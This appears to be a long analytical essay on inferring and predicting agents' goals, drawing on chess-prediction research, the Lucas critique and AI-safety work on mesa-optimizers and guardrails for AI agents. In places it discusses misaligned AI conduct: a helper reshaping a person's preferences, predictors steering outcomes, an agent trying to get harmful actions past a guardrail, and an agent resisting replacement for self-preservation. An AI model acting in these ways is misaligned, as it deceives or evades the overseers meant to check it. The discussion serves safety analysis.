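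A helper may even gain by changing what she wants. Suppose he is 99% sure that she wants to lose weight, and the best honest help is worth 10 to her. He could instead use adverts to turn her into a keen collector of free samples, who is easy to please. This is worth only 8 by the standards of her diet. But he gives a 1% chance to the idea that whatever she pursues after the adverts is what she truly wants, in which case the result is worth 500. The expected value of changing her is

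$$0.01 \times 500 + 0.99 \times 8 = 12.92$$

which is more than 10. An observer who looked only at her later behaviour would see someone who gets exactly what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that the helper has overridden her reward, because he has put her in a situation where her behaviour serves it badly.

A monitor that reads intent from a world model has a related problem even if it never acts. Suppose a hospital uses a world model to find staff who mean to steal medicine, and one nurse's tablet counts often come up short. She may be careless or a thief. If the world model has settled on an indifferent planner, the goal variable is zero for everyone, including thieves. If it has settled on a made-to-fit reward, a careless nurse appears to have wanted every shortfall. If it has settled on the reversed pair, an honest nurse who miscounts appears to be trying to steal and doing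 it badly. In all three cases the model may predict the missing tablets correctly, so checking its predictions would not reveal that the monitor is wrong about intent.

The hospital could apply the causal test by replacing the tablets on one ward with worthless dummies and telling the staff. The shortfall should then disappear if the nurse has been stealing the tablets to sell, and continue if she has been miscounting. The test needs no access to her thoughts, but it assumes that a thief prefers real tablets to dummies and acts on that preference.

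## Chess moves and whether prediction requires search

In the hospital, behaviour alone could not settle whether a nurse wanted the tablets. Chess removes most of that doubt about goals, because nearly everyone who plays a rated game wants to win it, but the player's planner is still unknown. This makes chess a good setting for asking whether a system must run its own search, generating possible futures and comparing them, to predict a goal-directed person.

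Suppose White can play a fork, moving a knight to a square from which it attacks both the black king and the black queen. Black must save his king, and the knight then captures the queen. A system could predict the fork in three ways. A program can search explicitly, playing through White's moves, Black's replies and White's next moves and scoring the resulting positions. A neural network that receives only the current position can look ahead internally, if training has given it steps that represent the king's escape and the capture of the queen. Or the network can store a heuristic, such as "a knight move that attacks king and queen is likely", without representing any later position.

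The three methods often agree, but they can differ if a distant black bishop can capture the knight on its new square. The explicit search finds the capture at Black's first reply. The heuristic misses it until training adds another heuristic about defended squares, which will have its own exceptions.

### Short and slow, long and fast

"She wants to win and looks ahead" is a short theory of a chess player. Suppose the rules of chess, a way of counting the pieces and the instruction to look ahead fit into 20,000 bits. A position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four for each side, means examining 30^8 positions, or about 656 billion. At a million positions a second, one prediction takes more than a week. Chess programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the result and in the best case leaves about 1.6 million positions.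 The pruning rule takes only a few lines of code, so it can make a planner much faster while adding little to its length.

Unlike search, heuristics such as the weights of AlphaGo's network in the earlier comparison take many bits to describe but little time to run. A network with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes about 2.2 billion bits to write down at eight bits per parameter. Its running time is the same for every position, however deep the tactics go.

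If both theories predicted equally well, a simplicity prior would favour the search by about two billion bits. A speed prior would hardly change this, because each further move of look-ahead adds only log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, to the search's penalty. The search could look more than 400 million moves ahead before the speed prior favoured the network. A fixed time limit can favour the network instead, because a search that doesn't finish in time makes no prediction.

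Training a neural network is more like setting a fixed limit than using either prior. Developers decide in advance how many parameters and layers the network has, and the network makes each prediction in one pass through the layers. Heuristics carry no extra penalty as long as they fit into the parameters, but a search has to fit into a fixed number of steps. A learner with an explicit prior would therefore favor the short goal-based theory, while a trained network would favor heuristics, even if both had the same data.

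### Predicting human moves

People do not play chess like perfect planners, so a model's accuracy matters as well as its length and speed. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested how well different systems predict the moves of players at a given skill level. They used games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating, a measure of playing strength, was 1525. They made nine test sets of 10,000 games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and left out the openings and any moves made in a rush at the end.

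One set of predictors came from Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches explicitly, limited to looking between one and 15 moves ahead. This amounts to a goal-based model that represents the player's degree of rationality as search depth. A second set came from different stages in the training of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with search and learns by playing against itself. The third set was Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games, 12 million for each rating band, and predicts moves without search.

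| Predictor | Best accuracy | Players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 5 moves ahead | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Limiting Stockfish's search made it weaker but did not make it better at predicting human moves. The strongest version predicted best for players of almost every level, including weak ones. Each Maia model, by contrast, did best on players close to the level of those whose games it had learned from. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did in nearly every comparison.

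This does not yet show that search is a bad way to predict people, because Stockfish and Leela did not learn from human games. Adding a small tree search to Maia is a cleaner test, and it made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, probably because search shifts the prediction towards better moves than the player would find. However, the engines in the table each chose a single move. A Boltzmann model that used an engine's scores would give some probability to every move, and a researcher could fit its β to each rating band. The results therefore count against only one kind of goal-based model, in which people play like an engine that looks less far ahead.

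Given enough games, a more accurate network can save more bits in encoding moves than it takes to describe the network. If each predictor gives the move it ranks first a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest equally among 29 other moves, a predictor that is right 41% of the time needs 3.84 bits per move, and one that is right 52% of the time needs 3.33. If the more accurate predictor is a network with ten million parameters that takes 80 million bits to describe, the savings offset its length after about 156 million moves, or three million games at 50 usable moves each. Each Maia model was trained on four times as many games. On a hundred games by one player, the network would save only about 2,600 bits.

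However, a learner needs to encode the network only once if it can describe each player briefly. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with one model for all skill levels. Its successor, Maia-3, takes the rating as an input and mixes two learned lists of 128 numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play. A rating of 1500 gives 70% weight to the weak list and 30% to the strong list. The rating serves the same purpose as β, but the network's parameters determine which mistakes go with it. Specifying one of 19 ratings takes about four bits per player.

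### Replacing a search with a learned guess

Stockfish, which really does search, is a harder case for heuristics than the imperfect play Maia had to predict. Amortised prediction replaces a computation that would otherwise run each time with a fast learned guess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried it on Stockfish's evaluations in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

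"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" took the positions from 10 million human games and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The paper then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate.

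The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign in lost positions while programs play on, because programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) calls such networks masters, arguing that the evidence does not support "grandmaster".

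The network solved 95.4% of the chess puzzles, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data solved 99.8%. Memorisation cannot explain the network's result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in training. The gap was larger in full games. In a tournament that rated players on a common scale, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. By the standard rating formula, Stockfish would take about 91% of the points between them. Leela's move-choosing network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 when it also simulated 400 lines of play, so search still greatly improves the play of a strong network.

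The learned guess also has weaknesses. When several moves all seem certain to win, the network may switch from one winning plan to another and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the top five moves all had estimates above 99%, so their program did use some search in won positions. In Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order but move as usual, the network's play falls towards amateur level, according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). The shuffle would barely weaken a search program, so the drop suggests that much of the network's skill consists of heuristics for familiar positions.

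### Look-ahead inside the network

A network without an external search may consider future moves while computing its output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check what information it stores at each one. From 900,000 puzzles with one winning first move, Jenner and colleagues kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not.

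In one puzzle White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before choosing the knight's. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the real board and on a slightly altered one, then copied the representation of a single square from the second run into the first. Copying the representation of the square where White's second move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move a lot, for example from 50% to 13%. Doing the same with the most influential unrelated square would reduce it from 50% to only about 37%.

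They also found that one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing it cut the probability the network gave the correct move from 50% to 18%, or by an equivalent amount. A simple probe could read White's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

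These results concern difficult puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected because look-ahead was likely to matter. They also cover only one line of play at a time, and a search would have to compare several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network processes information about moves up to seven ahead and about alternative lines, to an extent that varies greatly with the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also found that it processes several considerations in parallel.

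Finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these cases, but later layers favoured safer moves, often in place of a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened the network's tendency to avoid the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The theory that the network looks ahead and plays the best move it finds would therefore give wrong predictions for these puzzles, unless it was corrected with a heuristic about the network's caution.

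Maia-3 provides weaker evidence of look-ahead. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the network's rating input from 700 to 2500 and changed nothing else. Its processing of forks moved an average of 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, out of eight layers. Litman notes that strong human players plan further ahead, which would be consistent with this shift. But the processing of the network's preferred blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, and the shift was no larger for puzzles with a checkmate in three moves than for those with a checkmate in one. Later layers seem to handle more specialised patterns at high ratings, which need not involve looking further ahead.

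### Plans for boxes and rhymes

There is also evidence of planning in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves do. They consider an agent to be planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and lets the result influence what it does.

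Researchers trained probes to read two things for every square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, much like a known search method. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

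Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans. In levels with a short and a long solution, they altered the network's activations to represent the long route as planned and the short route as never taken. When they altered the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. When the route involved pushing a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. This is stronger evidence that the network uses its plans than a probe alone provides, since a probe can detect information the network never uses.

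*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar finding for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already represented possible last words such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". This is a case of planning in a system originally trained to predict the next piece of text that people write.

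### Inner optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows if training produces a system that searches. Training is itself a search over possible parameters for a network that scores well on the training objective, and they call this process the base optimizer. They call the resulting network a mesa-optimizer if it is also an optimizer, with an objective represented inside it. Leela's tree search is not a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote it.

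A network's inner objective can differ from its training objective, because training adjusts the network only according to its outputs. Suppose a developer trains a network to predict the moves of world-class players. The resulting network might predict what those players will do, or it might search for the winning move and output that. Either would do well, because world-class players usually play good moves. On beginners' games, a network that searches for winning moves would still output them, so it would fail to predict most blunders.

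Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure to compress favours inner optimizers, because a short search can replace a long list of heuristics, while a penalty on running time works against them. The same trade-off applies in chess. They also suggest that modelling people could make inner optimizers more likely. People often act as optimizers, so a system may need to represent optimization to predict them, and training might then put that machinery to other uses. Predicting human moves successfully does not by itself confirm this conjecture. Maia matched more human moves without an external search than with one, but this does not rule the conjecture out, because a network can search internally.

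### Using a search to predict and being steered by one

A network could contain a search and still be only a predictor. The difference lies in what the search chooses between and what happens to the result:

$$\text{predict: } P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)} \qquad\qquad \text{steer: } o^* = \arg\max_{o} U(o)$$

The formula on the left is the Boltzmann rule again. Its search runs over the player's moves *a* and scores them by the player's goal, and the result is a probability in a report. The search on the right runs over the system's own outputs *o* and scores them by *U*, a measure of how good each output's consequences are.

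Prediction and steering can be hard to tell apart when people act on the output. Suppose a screen shows the player with the white pieces the probability that she will find a fork. If it shows 40%, she pays no special attention and finds the fork 40% of the time. If it shows 90%, she looks harder and finds it 90% of the time. Either forecast is accurate once displayed. A system searching for ways to make White win would show 90%, and its forecasting record would look perfect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid rewarding such choices by keeping the effects of released forecasts out of training.

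The chess experiments cannot test this, because the games they use were already over when the network made its predictions. They can test whether an output follows the player's goal or a fixed one. Maia's success in predicting blunders is evidence that its output does not simply follow the goal of winning. A network that always chose the best move would not have matched each group of players best near the group's own rating. But Maia could still search internally for good moves as part of its prediction, with later layers adding the typical mistakes.

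Whether Leela's network is a predictor or a player depends on how its output is used. It was trained on the results of an earlier version's tree search, so in training it was a predictor of a searching player. If someone plays its top prediction on the board, it becomes a player, with the same parameters and the same look-ahead. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, another output of the same network, an estimate of the chance of winning, was higher for the correct move than for the chosen one in 97% of cases. If the network had a single inner objective, these two outputs would probably agree more often.

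The Sokoban interventions come closest to showing a search that controls behaviour, but they concern an agent trained to act. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the agent still solved the puzzle, so they changed its route but not its goal. This located the plan but not the objective it served. Finding the objective would require changing what the network plans for, for example by making it plan to push boxes towards an empty corner.

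A comparable test for a predictor would use players with unusual goals, such as people trying to lose. If a network has learned to predict such players and contains a search, researchers could check whether the search looks for losing moves for these players. If it looks for winning moves and later layers reverse the result, the predictions might be just as accurate, but the network would contain a search with a fixed goal that its outputs do not reveal.

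## Predicting the results of a stronger player without predicting the moves

The networks in the chess experiments had to predict a player's next move, but a spectator who plays badly can forecast who will win without doing that. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. His best guess at either player's next move is the best move he can find himself, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result.

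In his second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he expects to arrive, and he would expect it just as firmly if the friend lived in another part of the city. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets, but he doesn't need a map or the starting point.

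The same is true of a thermostat, which has no intelligence. Someone who sets it to 20° can predict tonight's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

### What a rating predicts

Chess ratings turn this kind of forecast into a number. In Arpad Elo's rating system, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the expected score of player *A* against player *B* depends only on the gap between their ratings:

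$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose a champion rated 2800 plays a club player rated 1500. The gap is 1,300 points, so the power of ten in the Elo formula is 10^(−1300/400) = 10^−3.25, or about 0.00056, and the champion's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.00056), or about 0.9994 per game. The club player would score, on average, one point in about 1,780 games.

The formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with ratings in place of values. It amounts to a goal-based model without a planner, since it assumes both players want to win and represents each player's ability with a single number learned from past results.

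The club player knows much less about the moves. If he can name the champion's next move 40% of the time, his chance of naming all 40 of the champion's moves in a game is about one in 8 × 10^15. If he spreads the remaining 60% evenly over 29 other moves, he needs about 155 bits to encode the champion's 40 moves, but less than a thousandth of a bit to encode the champion's win, ignoring draws.

The 0.9994 may be inaccurate, because players 1,300 points apart seldom meet in rated games and the figure depends mostly on the shape of the formula. A rating is also meaningful only within the pool of opponents it was measured against. For example, the chess network that learned Stockfish's evaluations was rated about 600 points higher against people than against other programs.

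### Why emulation is unavailable

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how an observer who faces a stronger program becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

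The argument for the first half uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Likewise, a club player who could run an emulation of the champion's thinking during a game could play the champion's moves and would no longer be the weaker player.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies this to an AI that designs its own successor. If the designer could check what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the designer. The designer therefore has to reason about the successor abstractly, which the paper calls Vingean reflection. In practice, the designer needs a statement of the form "whatever action the successor takes, the result will be acceptable", which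 does not name any action.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on the subject by the same two institute researchers, Soares and Fallenstein. It adds that the usual theory of expected utility does not capture this situation. The paper reviews agents that use formal proofs instead, which run into a problem that goes back to Kurt Gödel. An agent designing a successor would like to argue that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. Soares and Fallenstein report that a formal system that reasons this way becomes inconsistent, and that researchers have found only partial solutions.

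A reader's comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get every move right. This is correct, but if a program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes, a person who needs one second per position would take about 570 years to work out a single move. The principle therefore limits what a predictor can do in the time available. A slower computer with the program and a week to run it could emulate the player exactly.

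The principle also doesn't rule out partial prediction. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as a system that is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy notes that predictions better than chance are still possible. Maia predicted about half the moves of human players at many skill levels, but a predictor that is right half the time may still miss the moves that decide the game.

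Unpredictable moves are also poor evidence of strength. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program can surprise people by searching options that they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall. The prediction that the stronger player will win can fail in a very simple game. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a far more intelligent opponent can only draw.

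### Knowledge that move probabilities leave out

Arbital's page on Vingean uncertainty describes a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's move. The observer therefore assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves on every turn, but he expects Deep Blue to beat him and RandomBlue to play badly.

To see how this can be consistent, suppose that in each position three moves look equally good to the observer, but only one is sound and the other two lose a pawn. He gives each move a probability of one third, so either player's move takes 1.58 bits to encode. After nine such moves, RandomBlue will have lost six pawns on average, and Deep Blue, if it always finds the sound move, will have lost none. The observer knows that Deep Blue will choose the sound move, but he doesn't know which move that is, so his move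 probabilities don't reflect this knowledge. With unlimited computing power, he would see which move is sound, and his probabilities for Deep Blue's moves would reflect it.

A pinball is different. The probabilities of its bounces, worked through one by one, are enough to forecast where it ends up.

If Deep Blue plays a move the observer thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above the one he expected, so the move is probably better, and his own prospects worse, than he realised. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

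A learner that weighs theories would notice this difference only if its data included results, because "this is Deep Blue" and "this is RandomBlue" fit the moves equally well. If the first theory assigns a win 99% probability and the second assigns it 1%, one win favours the first by 99 to one, or 6.6 bits.

### Goals, options and ability

Forecasting a stronger player's results without predicting its moves requires knowing its goal, the options open to it and some bound on its ability. Errors in each of these can ruin the forecast in different ways.

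When the rating gap is wide, the stronger player's goal matters more than his rating. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has paid the champion to lose. His expected score then falls from 0.9994 to about 0.9894, a drop almost 18 times as large as the one caused by the risk that he tries to win and fails. In chess, the circumstances usually make the goal clear, but in other settings an agent's behaviour alone may fit several goals, as the dieter's did.

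Some predictions are possible without knowing an agent's goal. In an example from Arbital, someone finds a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for, because the same means are useful for many different goals.

Missing options are harder to handle, since the predictor does not know what is missing. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants a cool house. She would understand a plan to run river water over the walls but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because she does not know the physics behind it. Even in chess, a player has options beyond the board. *real is rich* lists bribing the referees and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

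Unknown options give the champion extra ways to win, so they make the forecast "he will win" more reliable but "he will win without hurting anyone" less reliable. We can use science to rule out some options in advance. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that we understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions.

The third requirement fails when the two sides are about equally strong. The formula gives an expected score of 0.5 for equal ratings, and gives the higher-rated player 0.64 for a gap of 100 points and 0.91 for a gap of 400. When ratings are equal, knowing that both players want to win doesn't help predict the winner. More detail, such as one player's weakness in endgames, then becomes worth the extra bits needed to represent it.

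### Must a guardrail match the agent?

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents, and suggest that it could guard any other AI system. It would estimate the probability of various harms from each action an agent proposes, and block the action if the risk exceeds what people are willing to accept. It seems natural to require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, since a weaker one could not predict what the agent will do.

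The guardrail has an advantage over the club player, though. It receives the proposed action before it is carried out, so it only has to predict the consequences. Judging a move is often easier than finding it. Once the champion has played a fork, the club player can see that it wins the queen. But the eleventh-century householder could not work out what the air conditioner does from the sketch, however long he studied it.

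A guardrail weaker than the agent could block any action it does not understand. Suppose it assigns a 0.1% probability to the agent having a harmful goal. An agent with a harmful goal proposes such actions 20% of the time, and a harmless agent does so 1% of the time. Seeing one such action then raises the probability of a harmful goal to about 2%. Blocking them all would stop only 1% of a harmless agent's actions.

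If the agent is much more capable than the guardrail, the harmless version may also propose puzzling actions 20% of the time. A puzzling action is then not evidence of a harmful goal, and blocking all of them loses a fifth of the useful work. A guardrail can therefore be weaker than the agent and still be safe if people accept that loss. They will find it hard to keep accepting it if the blocked actions are the most valuable ones.

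A guardrail that only matches the agent's ability may not be enough if the agent actively tries to get harmful actions past it. If the Elo formula applied, an evenly matched agent would succeed in half its attempts. With a 400-point advantage for the guardrail, the agent would succeed in one attempt out of eleven, but in ten attempts it would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance would be lower if people shut the agent down after its first failed attempt, so the procedure may matter as much as the guardrail's rating.

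### Harms that depend on the plan

Whether the guardrail needs the agent's plan depends on the harm. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to cut the cost of its medicines.

| Question | What the forecast needs |
|---|---|
| Will costs fall? | Goal and ability |
| Will it look for cheaper suppliers? | Goal, since nearly every plan includes this |
| Will it resist being replaced? | Goal, if replacement would stop it cutting costs |
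| Can it spend more than its account holds? | A complete list of its options |
| Will a ward run out of insulin in March? | The plan |

The answer to the third question draws on Bengio and colleagues' argument about self-preservation, which helps an agent achieve almost any other goal. Knowing an agent's goals is enough to predict whether its success will cause a harm when nearly every successful plan causes that harm, or when none does. Only some plans cause the insulin shortage, so the goals alone are not enough to predict it.

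Suppose 100 plans would meet the savings target, the agent is equally likely to choose any of them, and three of them leave the ward without insulin. A goal-based forecast gives a 3% risk, which is accurate on average but doesn't identify the three bad plans. A guardrail with a 1% risk limit would therefore block all 100 plans, and one with a 5% limit would allow them all. Yampolskiy asserts that most routes to a desirable state are unsafe, usually because of side effects. He does not measure this, but if he is right, a guardrail that relied on goals alone would have to block nearly every plan.

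Checking actions one at a time can also miss the risk of the whole plan. If each of 1,000 orders has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a shortage, every order passes a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one shortage is 63%.

### Could the problem be insoluble?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting systems more intelligent than ourselves may be impossible. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates. If people had a method for predicting whether an AI's actions will be safe, the method would have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself. The AI would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They conclude that no such method exists.

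Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate the reply that knowing the AI's goals is enough. They answer that if its goals merely summarise its behaviour, knowing them already requires predicting the behaviour. If it learned its goals in training, people may be mistaken about what it learned. For example, a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze might start painting the floor red once it has paint. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that explicitly building in a goal would solve the problem, but they consider this a fantasy with current methods. Their answer is strongest for trained AI systems and much weaker for a chess champion, whose goal nobody seriously doubts.

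They also concede that the argument applies only to predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Similarly, a champion can expect to beat a club player before considering a single move. The argument does not rule out Elo forecasts or the guardrail's estimates of harm, because both are probabilities, but it does count against promises to prove that an intelligent agent is safe.

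They cite the good regulator theorem (1970) against probabilistic methods, interpreting it to mean that anything that controls a system must share that system's structure. A controller of a highly intelligent AI would then be as complex as the AI and just as hard to trust. This reading seems too strong, because a thermostat controls a room while registering only whether the air is too cold. But unlike a room, an agent that wants to get past its guardrail might look for situations that the guardrail misjudges. A coarse model of the agent would then be least reliable in the cases where the guardrail most needs it.

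## Predicting behaviour under conditions not yet observed

Judging an untried plan requires predicting behaviour under conditions that the data do not cover. A model can fit the data very well and still fail under those conditions, depending on what it assumes will stay the same. A goal-based model assumes that the goal stays the same and derives the new behaviour from it. A flexible model fitted to behaviour assumes that people will keep responding as they did in the data. A model of the mechanism assumes that the brain's wiring and cells work as before, apart from whatever an experimenter alters.

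### Why a good forecasting rule fails when the policy changes

By the 1970s, economists were using large systems of equations fitted to past data, both to forecast and to compare policies that no government had yet tried. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the policy comparisons were invalid. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations, so their decisions change, and so do the equations.

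His simplest example is household spending. A household spends a fixed share *k* of its permanent income, which is the steady income that would be worth as much as the uncertain one it expects. It estimates this from its past incomes and gives recent years more weight. Leaving out random errors, an economist who watches the household can fit this rule:

$$c_t = k(1-\gamma)\,y_t + k\gamma(1-\rho)\sum_{j \ge 0} \rho^j\, y_{t-j}$$

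Here *c* is spending, *y* is income, γ is the household's discount factor, and ρ sets how slowly the weight on past years fades. The rule predicts well as long as income keeps fluctuating in the same way.

In a constructed example, *k* is 0.9, γ is 0.95 and ρ is 0.7. The government announces a permanent supplement of 1,000 a year. The household understands this and spends 900 more a year, starting in the first year. The rule forecasts an increase of about 300 in the first year, and its forecast approaches 900 only slowly. If the government instead announces a single payment of 1,000, the household spreads it over the future and spends 45 more this year. The rule again forecasts about 300, because it has no term for what the household was told. For a supplement that grows every year, Lucas shows that the error never disappears.

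Lucas's second example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The forecasts he examined assumed that firms expect any credit to be permanent, but governments use these credits temporarily, to stimulate the economy. A firm that expects the credit to end next year buys now what it would otherwise have bought later. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year would raise the desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method forecasts. For credits that are frequent but always brief, the factor is about seven. He expected the error to be smaller if firms adjust slowly, but still severalfold.

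The third example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for a rise in the price of their own goods. Suppose output rises by half a percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation, and firms expect inflation to be at its average of 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. A government that saw this pattern might aim for 4% every year, but firms would come to expect 4% and output would return to trend.

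Lucas accepted that the equations forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters refitted them often and adjusted them after each run of errors, so the forecasts followed behaviour as it drifted. He argued that this success was no evidence that the equations could predict how people would respond to a different policy. Keynesian economists later questioned how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s his argument explained, and looked mainly to other causes. Their objection concerns the size of the effect in one period and does not refute the logic of the argument.

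Lucas also acknowledged that his remedy lets outsiders predict how people will re-plan only if both groups understand the policy in the same way. If a government makes a series of unannounced decisions, people learn the pattern gradually, and nobody can forecast when they will recognize it. A goal-based model therefore needs to include people's beliefs about the new conditions as well as their goals.

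### A maze in which the wall moves

The same failure appears in a maze with three rows of three squares. A person starts in the middle of the bottom row and wants to reach the middle of the top row. Walls fill the centre and right squares of the middle row, so she goes left, up, up and right. Then the walls move, and the only opening in the middle row is on the right. A learner watching her could have learned three different things.

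| What the learner inferred | Its prediction after the wall moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Her moves in each square | Left, then up | Blocked |
| A score for each move in each square | Left, then up | Blocked |
| A reward for the top middle square | Right, up, up, left | Arrives |

The model in the second row of the table looks goal-based, but it fails in the second maze. Suppose the learner scores each move by how many steps it wastes in the first maze. Going left from the start scores 0, walking into the wall scores −1, and stepping right into the dead end scores −2, because she has to come back. A planner that maximises these scores reproduces her route exactly. In the second maze, pushing upwards from the bottom left square still scores 0, although a wall now blocks the way. No move scores higher, so the planner pushes against the wall for ever. The scores depend on the layout of the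 old maze as well as on her goal. This is another case of the ambiguity in inferred rewards that made the dieter's goal hard to identify.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes a test in which a simulated point had to go round a wall on the left in training and on the right afterwards. The method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's moves from the learner's, and derives a reward from the classifier. One version splits the classifier into a reward for each position and a separate term that absorbs the value of getting closer to the goal. Only this version reached the goal consistently after the wall moved. The copied policy and the rewards that depended on both position and move led the point back to the blocked path.

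They also proved that this works if the true reward depends only on the agent's situation and the environment's situations are sufficiently connected. Under these conditions, a learned reward that also depends only on the situation and reproduces the behaviour in one environment will produce the right behaviour however the effects of actions change. Conversely, only rewards of this kind carry over to every possible change.

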